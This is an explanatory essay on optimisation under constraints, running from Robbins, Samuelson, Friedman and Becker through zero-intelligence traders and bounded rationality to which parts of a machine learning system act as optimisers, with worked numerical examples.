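Economists defined their subject in terms of constraints before they defined it in terms of optimising. In his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, notes that he is often credited with the definition still most widely used. It covers how people use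 a free evening as well as a wage, because an evening is short and can go on a film, a second job or sleep. Robbins thought economics studied one aspect of all behaviour, the way scarcity shapes it.

This definition doesn't require people to choose well. They could share out scarce means by habit, from duty or by tossing coins. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, makes a similar point about a popular shorter version, "best use of scarce resources", which he calls incomplete because second-best and plainly wasteful uses deserve as much attention.

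Economists also assume that people choose the best option, but they assume little about what people want. In his Nobel lecture, the Chicago economist Gary Becker (1993) assumed that people maximise welfare as they themselves conceive it, whether they are selfish, loyal, spiteful or masochistic. The constraints he listed included income, time, imperfect memory and a limited capacity to calculate.

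### What a maximum adds

Such a loose assumption might seem to predict nothing. Samuelson (1970), in *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, recalls that consumer theory predicted almost nothing before the mid-1930s. Economists said that people maximised their satisfaction, and when pressed to define it, they replied that people would not have acted as they did unless it was satisfying. Samuelson wanted to know which observations would prove the assumption wrong.

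Firms make the simplest case. Suppose a workshop hires L hours of labour at £10 an hour and K hours of machine time at £5 an hour, and that its daily revenue in pounds is

20L + 15K + LK − L² − K²/2

The most profitable choice is 20 hours of labour and 30 hours of machine time, for a profit of £250. The table gives the best choice after various changes.

| Change | Labour | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
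| None | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Wage rises by £1 | 19 hours | 29 hours |
| Machine rate rises by £1 | 19 hours | 28 hours |
| Machine rate rises by £1, labour hours fixed | 20 hours | 29 hours |

When an input becomes more expensive, the workshop uses less of it, as one would expect. Less obviously, it also uses less of the other input. An extra pound on the wage reduces machine time by one hour, and an extra pound on the machine rate reduces labour by one hour. These two effects are equal because both come from the same revenue function. For small changes, the same is true of any firm that maximises profit with a smooth function of this type. Samuelson, who had never seen this tested, gave the example of a firm that buys more caviar when fertiliser becomes more expensive. If it is maximising profit, it must also buy more fertiliser when caviar becomes more expensive.

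The last row illustrates another general result, which Samuelson adapted from thermodynamics. A firm responds less to a price change when it can't adjust its other inputs, so demand for machine time should change more over a year than over a week.

Assuming that a firm maximises profit also makes its behaviour simpler to describe. A firm with 99 inputs has 99 demand functions, each depending on 99 prices. Without the assumption, an economist would have to record each function separately. With it, the economist can calculate them all from the firm's revenue function. Physicists similarly simplify their description of light by saying that it takes the quickest path, and Samuelson points out that nobody concludes from this that light deliberates.

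He also describes a well-known model of booms and slumps that does not correspond to any useful maximisation problem. In the model, spending raises incomes, and rising incomes prompt firms to invest, which adds to spending. Such an economy could be stable in 1950 and 1970 but unstable in 1960, even if every coefficient in 1960 was exactly halfway between its 1950 and 1970 values. We therefore can't assume that an economy is optimising something just because the people in it are.

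### Three defences of the assumption

Samuelson complained that people argued over whether corporations maximise profits without asking what observable difference it would make. People also argue about why firms would maximise profits at all.

Managers could work out how to maximise profit only if they knew how costs and sales respond to each of their options, and could do the calculation. They would also need a goal that still makes sense when the future is uncertain. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, took up Gerhard Tintner's argument that "maximise profit" is not such a goal. Suppose one project earns £100 for certain, and another earns £300 or loses £50, depending on the toss of a coin. The second project has the higher average, £125, but it earns more than the first only if the coin lands the right way. A manager can choose the higher average or accept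 a lower one for safety, but either choice requires a ranking of gambles, which the instruction to maximise profit doesn't provide.

When asked about their methods, managers often described something simpler than optimising, such as adding a customary margin to average cost. Herbert Simon argued that people lack the capacity to do much more than satisfice, as a house-seller does by taking the first acceptable offer.

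Milton Friedman answered this kind of evidence in a 1953 essay. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a later book about the essay, calls it the most cited and most controversial work on method in twentieth-century economics. Friedman's best-known example is an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by assuming he knew the equations of motion, measured the angles by eye and calculated very quickly. He does none of this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get much the same results. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves and chose the most profitable point. He thought asking businessmen how they made decisions was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

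This defence requires the predictions to be accurate in the circumstances where economists use them, and Friedman regarded specifying those circumstances as part of the theory. The predictions may hold in fewer circumstances than the formula suggests. If someone tilted the billiard table slightly, a player who really used the equations could correct for it at once, but one who played by feel would miss for a while. A new tax or an unfamiliar technology might likewise cause a firm to make mistakes for a while.

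The example also works only because the player is an expert. A beginner's shots don't resemble the solutions to any equations. Friedman therefore needed a reason to think firms are more like experts than beginners, and he argued that competition provides one. Firms that act like profit maximisers, whether from habit or by chance, prosper and expand, while the others lose money and eventually close.

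Alchian had already made this argument from survival, but he drew a weaker conclusion. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours. If the petrol stations move to another road, the traffic will move too, although no traveller has changed route. In the same way, a rise in wages could reduce the amount of labour that firms use per machine even if no manager adjusted her workforce. Firms that already used less labour would have lower costs and would be more likely to survive.

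Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. An observer who met only those pairs might credit the leaders' success to skill, although it came from luck.

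Selection produces firms that maximise profit only if someone has tried the most profitable method, the method survives long enough to spread, other firms copy it accurately, and conditions stay the same in the meantime. Natural selection leads to the best feasible trait under similarly special conditions. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, and noted that firms that copy badly sometimes find something better by accident.

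But a firm needs only a profit to survive, not the largest possible one. Suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for £1.30, £1.40 and £1.60, and bread sells at £1.50. The third bakery closes, but the second survives even though it is less efficient than the first. If the price falls to £1.35, only the first remains. There may still be a way to make a loaf for £1, but if nobody has tried it, competition among these three cannot select it. "What really counts is the various actions actually tried", Alchian wrote, and he thought economists might be too optimistic if they expected survivors to end up at the true optimum.

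His readers interpreted the argument differently. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire the paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, combine the two views, saying that firms can't really maximise profits but that economists may model them as if they did. The bakery example suggests a limit to this kind of modelling. Selection among bakeries supports the prediction that more expensive flour will favour those that waste less of it, but not that bread will be as cheap as possible.

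### Buyers who choose at random

Selection removes firms that go bankrupt, but shoppers who choose badly stay in the market, so it is a poor defence of the assumption that consumers maximise. In 1962 Becker instead asked how much of the theory of demand would still hold if consumers were not rational at all.

Suppose each buyer spends £100 on two goods that both cost £1 a unit. They can buy any combination that adds up to 100 units. Becker's buyers pick one of these combinations at random, each equally likely. Their purchases of the first good are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the average is 50. If the price of the first good rises to £2, nobody can buy more than 50, so purchases are spread evenly between 0 and 50 and the average falls to 25. The buyers have no preferences, but on average they still buy less of a good when its price rises.

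Peck (2006) generalises this. If buyers on average spend a share α of their income I on a good with price p, and α doesn't depend on the price, they buy αI/p on average. Here α is a half. The shopper who scored her baskets of rice and lentils as ln x + ln y also spends half her income on each food, so in this market she too would buy 50 units and then 25. A crowd of random buyers therefore has the same demand curve as a crowd of copies of her.

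The resemblance holds only for large groups of buyers. A random buyer who picks again after the price has doubled has a one in four chance of buying more than before. With a thousand buyers, the average purchase will almost always be within three units of 50 before the price doubles and within three units of 25 afterwards.

The price rise also makes the buyers poorer, and economists usually want to separate that effect from the change in relative prices. If each buyer's income rises to £150, they can still afford the old average basket of 50 units of each good. Purchases of the first good are then spread evenly between 0 and 75 units, averaging 37.5. So random buyers cut back on average even when compensated for the higher price.

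Becker also considered habitual buyers, who are irrational in a different way because they stick to what they bought before. When the price of the first good doubles, they can no longer afford any old basket that contained it, so they have to change what they buy. The table compares several types of buyer, all with an income of £100 and the second good priced at £1. The habitual buyers start out spread evenly over the possible baskets.

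| How buyers choose | Average bought at £1 | Average bought at £2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random among the baskets that cost £100 | 50 | 25 |
| By the highest value of ln x + ln y | 50 | 25 |
| By habit, keeping their purchases of the second good unchanged | 50 | 25 |
| By habit, keeping their purchases of the first good unchanged if they can afford to | 50 | 37.5 |
| To have equal amounts of both, as with left and right shoes | 50 | 33.3 |
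| By taking a high price as a sign of quality, and spending £30 on the good at £1 but £80 at £2 | 30 | 40 |

The budget sets the maximum that anyone can buy, and the price rise cuts that maximum from 100 to 50 in every row. This cut alone lowers average purchases in every row except the last. Buyers in the last row have the same budget, but the price changes how they choose as well as what they can afford. *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, gives the condition Becker needed, that buyers tend to consume more of a good when more of it is within their reach. The constraint therefore determines the direction of the change for many kinds of buyers, but the size of the change depends on how they choose.

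A buyer who maximises may still buy more of a good when its price rises. Suppose a household has £10 a week and needs 8 kilograms of food. Meat costs £3 a kilogram and potatoes cost £1, and the household prefers meat. It buys 7 kilograms of potatoes and 1 of meat. If potatoes go up to £1.20, it can no longer afford that much meat and still get 8 kilograms of food, so it buys about 7.8 kilograms of potatoes and 0.2 of meat. Samuelson mentions the same possibility for poor Irish peasants. Becker's random buyers would never, on average, buy more of a good because its price rose.

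Becker meant his result to defend ordinary economics. In a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, he attributed downward-sloping demand to a general principle that covers rational behaviour and much irrational behaviour. If markets behave the same way in either case, continuing to assume that people are rational does no harm.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi disagrees in a blog post, *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). He calls Becker's paper brilliant but thinks it is strange to keep an assumption because it is superfluous. In his view, Becker showed that economic laws come from institutions, and the same people would produce different laws under different institutions. Buyers have budgets because shops don't hand over goods without payment. Firms can't make losses for ever, so supply rises when a higher price allows more of them to stay in business.

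The result also weakens Friedman's argument. If random buyers and maximisers both buy less when the price rises, then seeing real buyers do so doesn't favour either theory. Moscati and Tubaro, in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, treat random choice as a rival hypothesis and find the "as if" defence weak. To choose between the theories, economists have to test something on which their predictions differ, such as whether each individual's choices are consistent with one another.

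### Traders who bid at random

Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not eliminated rationality, since he still assumed that consumers respond to prices but don't set them. In a real market, somebody has to notice a shortage and ask for a higher price.

Gode and Sunder (1993) went further by letting random traders set the prices. They studied the double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. They replaced people with computer programs that named prices at random. The programs, which they called zero-intelligence traders, did not seek profit, remember earlier prices or learn.

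Gode and Sunder ran the auctions in two versions. In one, the programs could name any price in the permitted range. In the other, a buyer could not bid more than the item was worth to it, and a seller could not ask for less than its cost. They measured efficiency as the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gain. The gain from a trade is the item's value to the buyer minus its cost to the seller. The price affects only how the two divide that gain.

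With the ban on losses, efficiency was close to 100%, and human traders in the same markets did only slightly better. Without the ban, efficiency was lower. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure rather than the traders' motives or intelligence.

A market with four people shows how the ban on losses works. A concert ticket is worth £10 to Ann and £2 to Ben. Cara has a spare ticket that is worth nothing to her, and Dev has one that is worth £8 to him. The largest possible gain is £10, which happens if Ann buys Cara's ticket and Dev keeps his. Suppose random buyers and sellers meet in pairs, each names a price between £0 and £10, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Without the ban, they keep meeting until both tickets are sold. The tickets are then worth a total of £12 to Ann and Ben, compared with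 £8 to Cara and Dev. The gain is £4 out of a possible £10, an efficiency of 40%.

With the ban, Ben never bids more than £2 and Dev never asks for less than £8, so those two can't trade. Ann and Cara trade in half of their meetings, Ann and Dev in a tenth of theirs, and Ben and Cara also in a tenth. So in five cases out of seven, Ann and Cara trade first, after which no other trade is allowed and efficiency is 100%. In the other two, both tickets are eventually sold and efficiency is 40%. Average efficiency is therefore 83%.

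The rules of the auction can raise efficiency further. Suppose all four name a price in each round, and only the higher bidder and the seller asking the lower price may trade. Ben can then win only when Ann happens to bid less than he does, and average efficiency rises to 97%, even though the traders are no cleverer than before. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient*, argue along these lines that observable market rules cause high efficiency as long as people follow them.

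The ban on losses may not be one of those rules. An ordinary auction would let Ben pay £9 for a ticket worth £2 to him, because the auctioneer doesn't know how much he values it. An experimenter can enforce the ban only because she assigned the values herself. A trader who refuses every losing deal seems to have at least a modest goal. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* argues that the programs were more rational than people had believed, because their trades improved their position without maximising it. On this reading, Gode and Sunder put part of the traders' goal into the constraint. The objection applies less to Becker's budgets, because a shop can refuse a customer who has run out of money.

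Cliff and Bruten made a different criticism in *Zero is Not Enough*. They showed that when supply and demand are not symmetrical, random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price, at which the amount people want to buy equals the amount others want to sell. Suppose ten buyers each value an item at £10, and twenty sellers can each make one for £2. Sellers who wanted a profit would undercut one another until the price was about £2. Random sellers ask for anything between £2 and £10, and random buyers bid anything up to £10. If they meet in pairs and trade at the midpoint when a bid exceeds an asking price, the average price is £6.

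Yet this market is perfectly efficient once all ten buyers have an item, since each trade yields a gain of £8 whoever the seller is. The random traders reach an efficient allocation, but at prices far from the competitive level. Sellers receive half the gain, whereas competition would have left them almost none. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts that some market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence and others do not.

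### Is a market an optimiser?

The ticket auction fits the broad definition of an optimiser fairly well, with the total gain from trade as its goal. The feasible set contains every way of distributing the two tickets among the four people. With the ban on losses and the rule about the best offers, the auction usually reaches the distribution with the largest total gain. It also responds when that distribution changes. If Dev loses interest in the band and values his ticket at only £1, the total gain is largest when Ann and Ben both have tickets, and random trading with the ban on losses will produce that result. The traders don't need to want a high total gain, or even know what it is.

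However, this goal is measured in pounds, and some people have more money than others. Ben may love the band as much as Ann does but offer less because he is poor. Economists therefore usually make the more cautious claim that markets lead to a Pareto efficient allocation. This means that no feasible change would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

The first welfare theorem gives conditions under which a whole economy of competitive markets has this property. It assumes that

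- everyone takes prices as given, so that no buyer or seller is powerful enough to influence them;
- consumers choose the best basket they can afford and firms choose the most profitable production plan;
- consumers always want a little more of something;
- there is a market for everything that anybody cares about, so that nobody's choices affect others except through prices;
- buyers and sellers know what they are trading.

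If prices then balance supply and demand in every market, the resulting allocation is Pareto efficient. To see why, suppose another feasible allocation made one person better off and nobody worse off. The person who gained would have bought her new basket if she could have afforded it, so it must cost more than her income. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as their income, or they could have bought it and spent the money left over on something better still. Together, the new baskets would cost more than everybody's combined income. But all the value of what the economy produces goes to somebody as income, and firms have already chosen the plans worth most at these prices, so no feasible allocation can cost more than that combined income. The supposed improvement is therefore impossible.

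No real economy fully meets any of these conditions. If a factory's smoke ruins its neighbours' washing and there is no market in clean air, the factory has no reason to count the damage. Like each defector in the prisoner's dilemma, it does the best it can for itself while the group does badly.

Even when its conditions hold, the theorem doesn't imply that a market maximises any goal that people have agreed on. Suppose a market has 100 kilograms of rice at £1 a kilogram and 50 of lentils at £2, and its only two shoppers both rank baskets by ln x + ln y, where x and y are the kilograms of rice and lentils. If each shopper has £100, each buys 50 kilograms of rice and 25 of lentils. If one has £180 and the other £20, the richer buys 90 of rice and 45 of lentils, and the poorer buys 10 and 5. Supply equals demand at the same prices in both cases, and both allocations are Pareto efficient.

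Adding up the shoppers' scores can favour either allocation, depending on the scale. With the original scores, the total is 14.3 for the equal allocation and 12.2 for the unequal one. If we instead score each shopper by multiplying the quantities, the totals are 2,500 and 4,100, so the unequal allocation has the higher total. Both scales give each shopper the same ranking and purchases, so we can't use the shoppers' choices to decide which scale is right.

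We can find a goal that the market maximises in each case. The unequal allocation gives the highest total if the richer shopper's logarithmic score counts nine times as much as the poorer one's, and the equal allocation does so if both scores count the same. These weights are the shoppers' shares of income. Moving £80 from one shopper to the other would therefore change the goal that the market appeared to pursue, without changing what either shopper wanted.

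Samuelson says that he and Abram Bergson spent years trying to understand what Adam Smith's "invisible hand" was supposed to maximise. In 1938 Bergson connected Pareto's narrow concept to a broader one, a welfare function that ranks whole allocations according to social norms. Such a function could rank the equal and the unequal allocation, but somebody has to supply the norms, because prices don't contain them.

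The theorem also depends on people choosing what is best for them, which Becker's random buyers don't do. Suppose the two shoppers have £100 each and choose at random, and one buys 70 kilograms of rice and 15 of lentils while the other buys 30 and 35. All the food is sold at the same prices as before. Both shoppers would prefer 50 and 25, which they could get if the first swapped 20 kilograms of rice for 10 of lentils. Someone who knew only the prices and the total amounts sold could not tell this market from the efficient one. Shalizi concludes that Becker's argument undermines welfare economics, which relies on choices to reveal what people value.

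## Are limits on information and computation constraints too?

A shopper who buys rice and lentils in the wrong proportions may have failed to optimise, or she may have made the best choice she could without knowing all the prices and with only two minutes to decide. Which description is right depends on whether her ignorance and slow arithmetic count as constraints, as her budget does.

Herbert Simon argued that a limit on calculation can restrict a chooser just as top speed restricts an animal, so part of an organism's environment may lie inside its own skin. To show how severe this limit is in chess, he estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ variations. A player who looks for a clearly won position instead of the best one has far less to calculate. When Simon tried something like this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations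 in each.

### The cost of searching

Like Simon's satisficer, an optimiser would stop searching early if further search cost something. *The Economics of Information* (Stigler, 1961) analyses a buyer who must ask sellers for their prices one by one. According to Healthcare Economist's summary, the buyer should keep searching until the expected saving from one more enquiry equals its cost.

Suppose kettle prices are spread evenly between £10 and £20. The lowest price among n shops is then 10 + 10/(n + 1) on average, so the fourth shop saves a buyer about 50p and the fifth about 33p. If each visit takes time she values at 40p, she should visit four shops. Someone buying ten kettles for an office saves ten times as much per visit and should visit 15.

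She can do better still by deciding after each visit whether to go on. The best rule is to buy from the first shop that charges less than £12.83, because at that price another visit would save 40p on average, which is what the visit costs. Following this rule is satisficing with an aspiration level that she calculates. Simon derived a similar rule for his house-seller, who should accept any offer at least as high as the price she can expect if she waits.

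Simon objected that people rarely know enough to do the calculation. The house-seller would need to know the probability of every possible offer on every future day. If kettles in the buyer's town actually cost between £14 and £24, a buyer who holds out for a price below £12.83 will search for ever. Simon's more "bumbling" seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. A buyer who did the same would raise her limit after seeing a few prices above it, without calculating any probabilities.

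### Deciding how long to decide

The buyer could collect some prices before setting her limit, but then she has to decide how many to collect. Working that out also takes time, so she has to decide how much time to spend on it, and so on. This regress problem arises because deciding how long to think itself takes thought.

The same problem arises in computing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that a program designed to find the best chess move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The statistician I. J. Good proposed taking into account the resources that deliberation uses, which the paper interprets as choosing the best sequence of calculations for each decision. But finding that sequence also takes calculation, and is often harder than the original problem.

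Chess programmers stop the regress with simple rules, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to look. These rules work well in practice, but Russell and Subramanian see no reason to think they are optimal.

### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to change what the options are. Instead of the best action, they ask for the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment. They call this standard bounded optimality:

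l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the average score when M runs the program in E. Slow programs automatically lose points because the environment keeps changing while they calculate.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, although their number has about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected results in chess tournaments. Nobody knows which one, but it exists, so bounded optimality is always possible.

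One of their examples is a machine that reads postcodes and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three methods, whose qualities and running times come from another of their examples. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the first ten seconds, and the machine scores nothing if no method finishes before the next letter arrives.

| Program | Quality of result | Running time | Average score | Average score at double speed |
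|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| A, then B | 0.2, then 0.5 | 7 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |

On the slower machine, no program beats B, even though C reads postcodes more accurately. Doubling the speed makes C better than B and raises the best possible score from 0.25 to 0.455. The machine's speed is therefore a binding constraint in the same sense as a shopper's budget.

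Finding the best program is usually very hard, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets this standard if it would do at least as well on a machine faster by some fixed factor as any other program does on the original machine. For the three methods above, they construct a program that runs the best method for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well as the best program on the original machine, whatever the pattern of deadlines.

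The program no longer faces the regress, because its designer has already decided how long it should compute. The designer's time is limited too, so the regress still applies to the designer. But it matters less at that stage, because the designer does the work once and the machine may use the result on millions of letters.

Evolution and learning can take the designer's place. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, an essay on why explicit optimisation is rare in living things, gives the example of a child who avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts. She couldn't feasibly predict how a stubbed toe would affect the number of children she eventually has. Selection could favour the pain response without any such prediction, because it acted on what happened to her ancestors. But selection doesn't reliably produce the best feasible trait, and a rule that worked for her ancestors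 may fail in new surroundings.

Bounded optimality also depends on where we draw the line between machine and program. Suppose someone never learned long multiplication and guesses the answers. If we count her schooling as part of the machine, guessing may be the best she can do. If we count only her brain, which could have learned the method, guessing is a poor program.

### Putting a price on information

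Another approach keeps ordinary actions as the options and charges the chooser for information. Suppose that without any thought a chooser would pick option x with probability p₀(x), and that thinking changes this to p(x). The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

It is zero if the chooser keeps to the default and grows as the choice moves away from it. (Engineers use the same quantity as a penalty when they fine-tune language models.) If U(x) is the value of option x and T is the price of a unit of divergence, the chooser maximises

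Σ p(x)U(x) − T Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so Lagrange's method adds the term ν(1 − Σ p(x)). Setting the slope with respect to each p(x) to zero gives

U(x) − T ln[p(x)/p₀(x)] − T − ν = 0

This makes p(x) proportional to p₀(x)e^(U(x)/T). Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the softmax rule:

p(x) = p₀(x)e^(U(x)/T) / Σ p₀(y)e^(U(y)/T)

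The sum in the denominator runs over all the options y. Because the objective is concave, this solution is the global maximum.

If a chooser has two options worth 1 and 0, and picks each half the time by default, then at T = 1 it picks the better one with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. At T = 0.25 it does so 98% of the time. Making some mistakes is optimal at T = 1, because picking the better option 73% of the time scores 0.62 after subtracting the information penalty, compared with 0.31 for always picking it and 0.5 for tossing a coin.

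The chooser's default habit also matters. If the chooser would pick the worse option nine times out of ten by habit, it picks the better one only 23% of the time at T = 1, but 86% of the time at T = 0.25.

A limit on information can replace the penalty on it. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) sets an upper bound on the divergence and notes that this bound determines the trade-off between value and information use. T is then the shadow price of information. If the default is an even split between two options, a chooser limited to 0.16 bits picks the better one 73% of the time. With 0.87 bits it does so 98% of the time, and with one bit it always does.

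A penalty on information and a limit on it lead to different behaviour when the stakes change, as they did for the penalised and budgeted shoppers when their incomes doubled. If the better option becomes worth 2 instead of 1, a chooser with a penalty of T = 1 uses more information and picks that option 88% of the time. A chooser limited to 0.16 bits is already using them all, so it still picks the better option 73% of the time.

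The chooser doesn't have to calculate a divergence to do any of this. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes a procedure that draws options at random and stops when it accepts one. For the two options above, with T = 1, it would draw one by tossing a coin. It would always accept the better option, but accept the worse one only 37% of the time and otherwise toss again. It ends up with the better option in 73% of cases. The procedure is a random version of satisficing, and it avoids the regress because it doesn't involve calculating how long to search. To an outside observer, it appears to trade value against information.

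Economists have their own version, rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists it among the uses of the same penalty. In this theory, the chooser decides what to learn about the world and incurs a penalty for each bit learned. The theory could explain why people don't spend less as their bank balance falls, even though they could check it for free. Checking takes attention, which they may need for something else.

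### Are people's mistakes well adapted?

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) turned these ideas into a method for psychology. A researcher specifies the problem a person has to solve, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which strategy gives the best results after counting the time and effort against them, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have usually solved this optimisation problem already and left people with simple rules, so the method doesn't assume that people solve it in their heads.

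An early test concerned anchoring, people's tendency to start from an initial guess and adjust it too little. In two experiments, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys independently varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their guesses less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher. Both responses were in the right direction, but this alone doesn't show that people adjusted by the right amount.

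Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured the drawbacks and benefits of thinking in 12.49 million online games. For each position, they had a chess engine choose one move after a shallow search and another after a deep one. They defined the benefit of thinking as the difference in the chance of winning between the two moves, so it was zero when the engine chose the same move both times.

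Players thought for longer when thinking was more useful. When the benefit of thinking was 40 percentage points rather than zero, they spent about 0.67 seconds longer on a position in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds longer in ten-minute games. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest.

To measure the value of time on the clock, the researchers calculated how much less often players won from similar positions when they had less of it. This measure didn't use the players' thinking times, so nobody could have tuned it to fit them. A player who best balanced the benefit of thinking against the value of the time used would spend longer on a move when the benefit was larger, but each further increase in the benefit would add less time. Real players did the same. The match covers only the shape of the curve, not the number of seconds, because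 the researchers had to choose a factor for converting the engine's computing time into human thinking time.

The players also departed from the policy. It calls for faster moves as the clock runs down, but people were slowest with an intermediate amount of time left. Even with the same position and time remaining, their speed depended on the type of game, which should have made no difference. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each type of game and reuse it.

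Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to reading when the constraint itself changes. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, they gave 39 people 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text, tracked their eyes and then tested their comprehension. They also trained a model reader, with limited vision and memory, to maximise comprehension while keeping down eye movements and reading time.

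| Human readers | 30 seconds | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Words per minute | 191 | 166 |
| Share of words skipped | 39% | 31% |
| Rate of looking back | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 59% | 83% |

The model changed in the same direction on all four measures. With unlimited memory, it answered 85% of the questions correctly, averaged over the time limits, compared with 72% for people. But it hardly ever looked back, with a rate of 0.07 compared with 0.46. So in the model, looking back is largely a way of coping with a poor memory.

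The correlation of 0.9999 between the model and the readers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools reading speeds of around 170 with proportions below 1. Any model that gets the speeds roughly right will score highly, and even the version with unlimited memory reached 0.93. The model's reward also included factors that depended on the time available, so the experiment doesn't completely separate a change in constraints from a change in goal.

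### Can a cost excuse any mistake?

Critics of resource-rational analysis make much the same objection as Gould and Lewontin, that a researcher can always invent a cost that makes a mistake optimal. Under the softmax rule, for example, T is 1 if someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time, and about 2.5 if she picks it 60% of the time. Some value of T fits every frequency between 50% and 100%, and a suitable default can fit the rest, so a single frequency can't count against the theory.

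Two choice frequencies can test the model if T stays the same. Someone who picks the better option 73% of the time when it is worth 1 more than the other should pick it 88% of the time when it is worth 2 more, and 95% when it is worth 3 more. If her accuracy stays near 73% as the stakes rise, the assumption of a fixed price of information is wrong, although a fixed limit on information might be right. If her accuracy falls, both assumptions are wrong, unless the researcher can show independently that higher stakes make thinking harder.

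Lieder and Griffiths reply to the critics that researchers must either base the constraints they assume on evidence or test them. The chess study did this by using win rates to measure how much spending time hurts a player's chances, much as tissue sections supported the revised constraint in the dung fly model. But Lieder and Griffiths agree with a commentator that researchers can also assume people are optimal to work out people's constraints. Using the same data as evidence that people are optimal would then be circular.

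They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they cite at least one unfavourable result. In some experiments, people watch moving dots, judge which way most of them are going and earn points for correct answers. Waiting longer improves accuracy but leaves time for fewer judgements. Researchers can calculate the waiting time that earns the most points per second, and people wait longer than that. If researchers found separate evidence that people dislike being wrong, that dislike would explain the delay.

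## Which parts of a machine learning system are optimisers?

Biologists and economists have to infer what a dung fly or a shopper is maximising. In machine learning, people write down the objective and can inspect every part of the system, but they can still attribute the objective to the wrong part.

In a machine learning system, the training procedure, the trained model and any agent built from the model could each be an optimiser. A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task. The result is a trained model, which turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as the next word. Developers can build an agent by running a model in a loop. The model proposes an action, a program carries it out with tools such as a web browser, and the result becomes part of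 the model's next input.

| | Training procedure | Trained model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Low loss, or high reward, in training | Whatever its weights lead it to favour, if anything | Usually the task in its instructions |
| Options | Settings of the weights | Possible outputs | Sequences of actions |
| Constraints | Architecture, compute, starting point | Fixed weights, limited calculation for each output | Tools, permissions, time, money |

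### Training by gradient descent

The training procedure is the clearest case. Its goal is a low loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples. A language model's loss falls as it gives more probability to the words that actually come next. The usual method is gradient descent, which found the square root of two by moving a single number downhill in small steps. In training, it moves every weight at once:

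new w = w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the list of its slopes, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In large networks, each step usually uses a random batch of examples, so the slopes are estimates.

The architecture, meaning the fixed structure of the formula, limits what training can achieve. A network that computes ax + b can represent only straight lines, so training cannot fit it to a curve. Compute limits the size of the network and the number of training steps. The starting point matters because a procedure that moves by small steps can reach only some settings from a given start, like the soap film that stayed in the longer network.

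The training data limit the result differently. An error on an input outside the data doesn't affect the loss. Strictly, the data are part of the objective rather than a constraint, because changing them changes how the settings rank.

### When the loss does not settle the outcome

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and its output is a times its first input plus b times its second. Its only training example has inputs of 1 and 2 and a correct answer of 5. The loss is (a + 2b − 5)², which is zero whenever a + 2b = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2).

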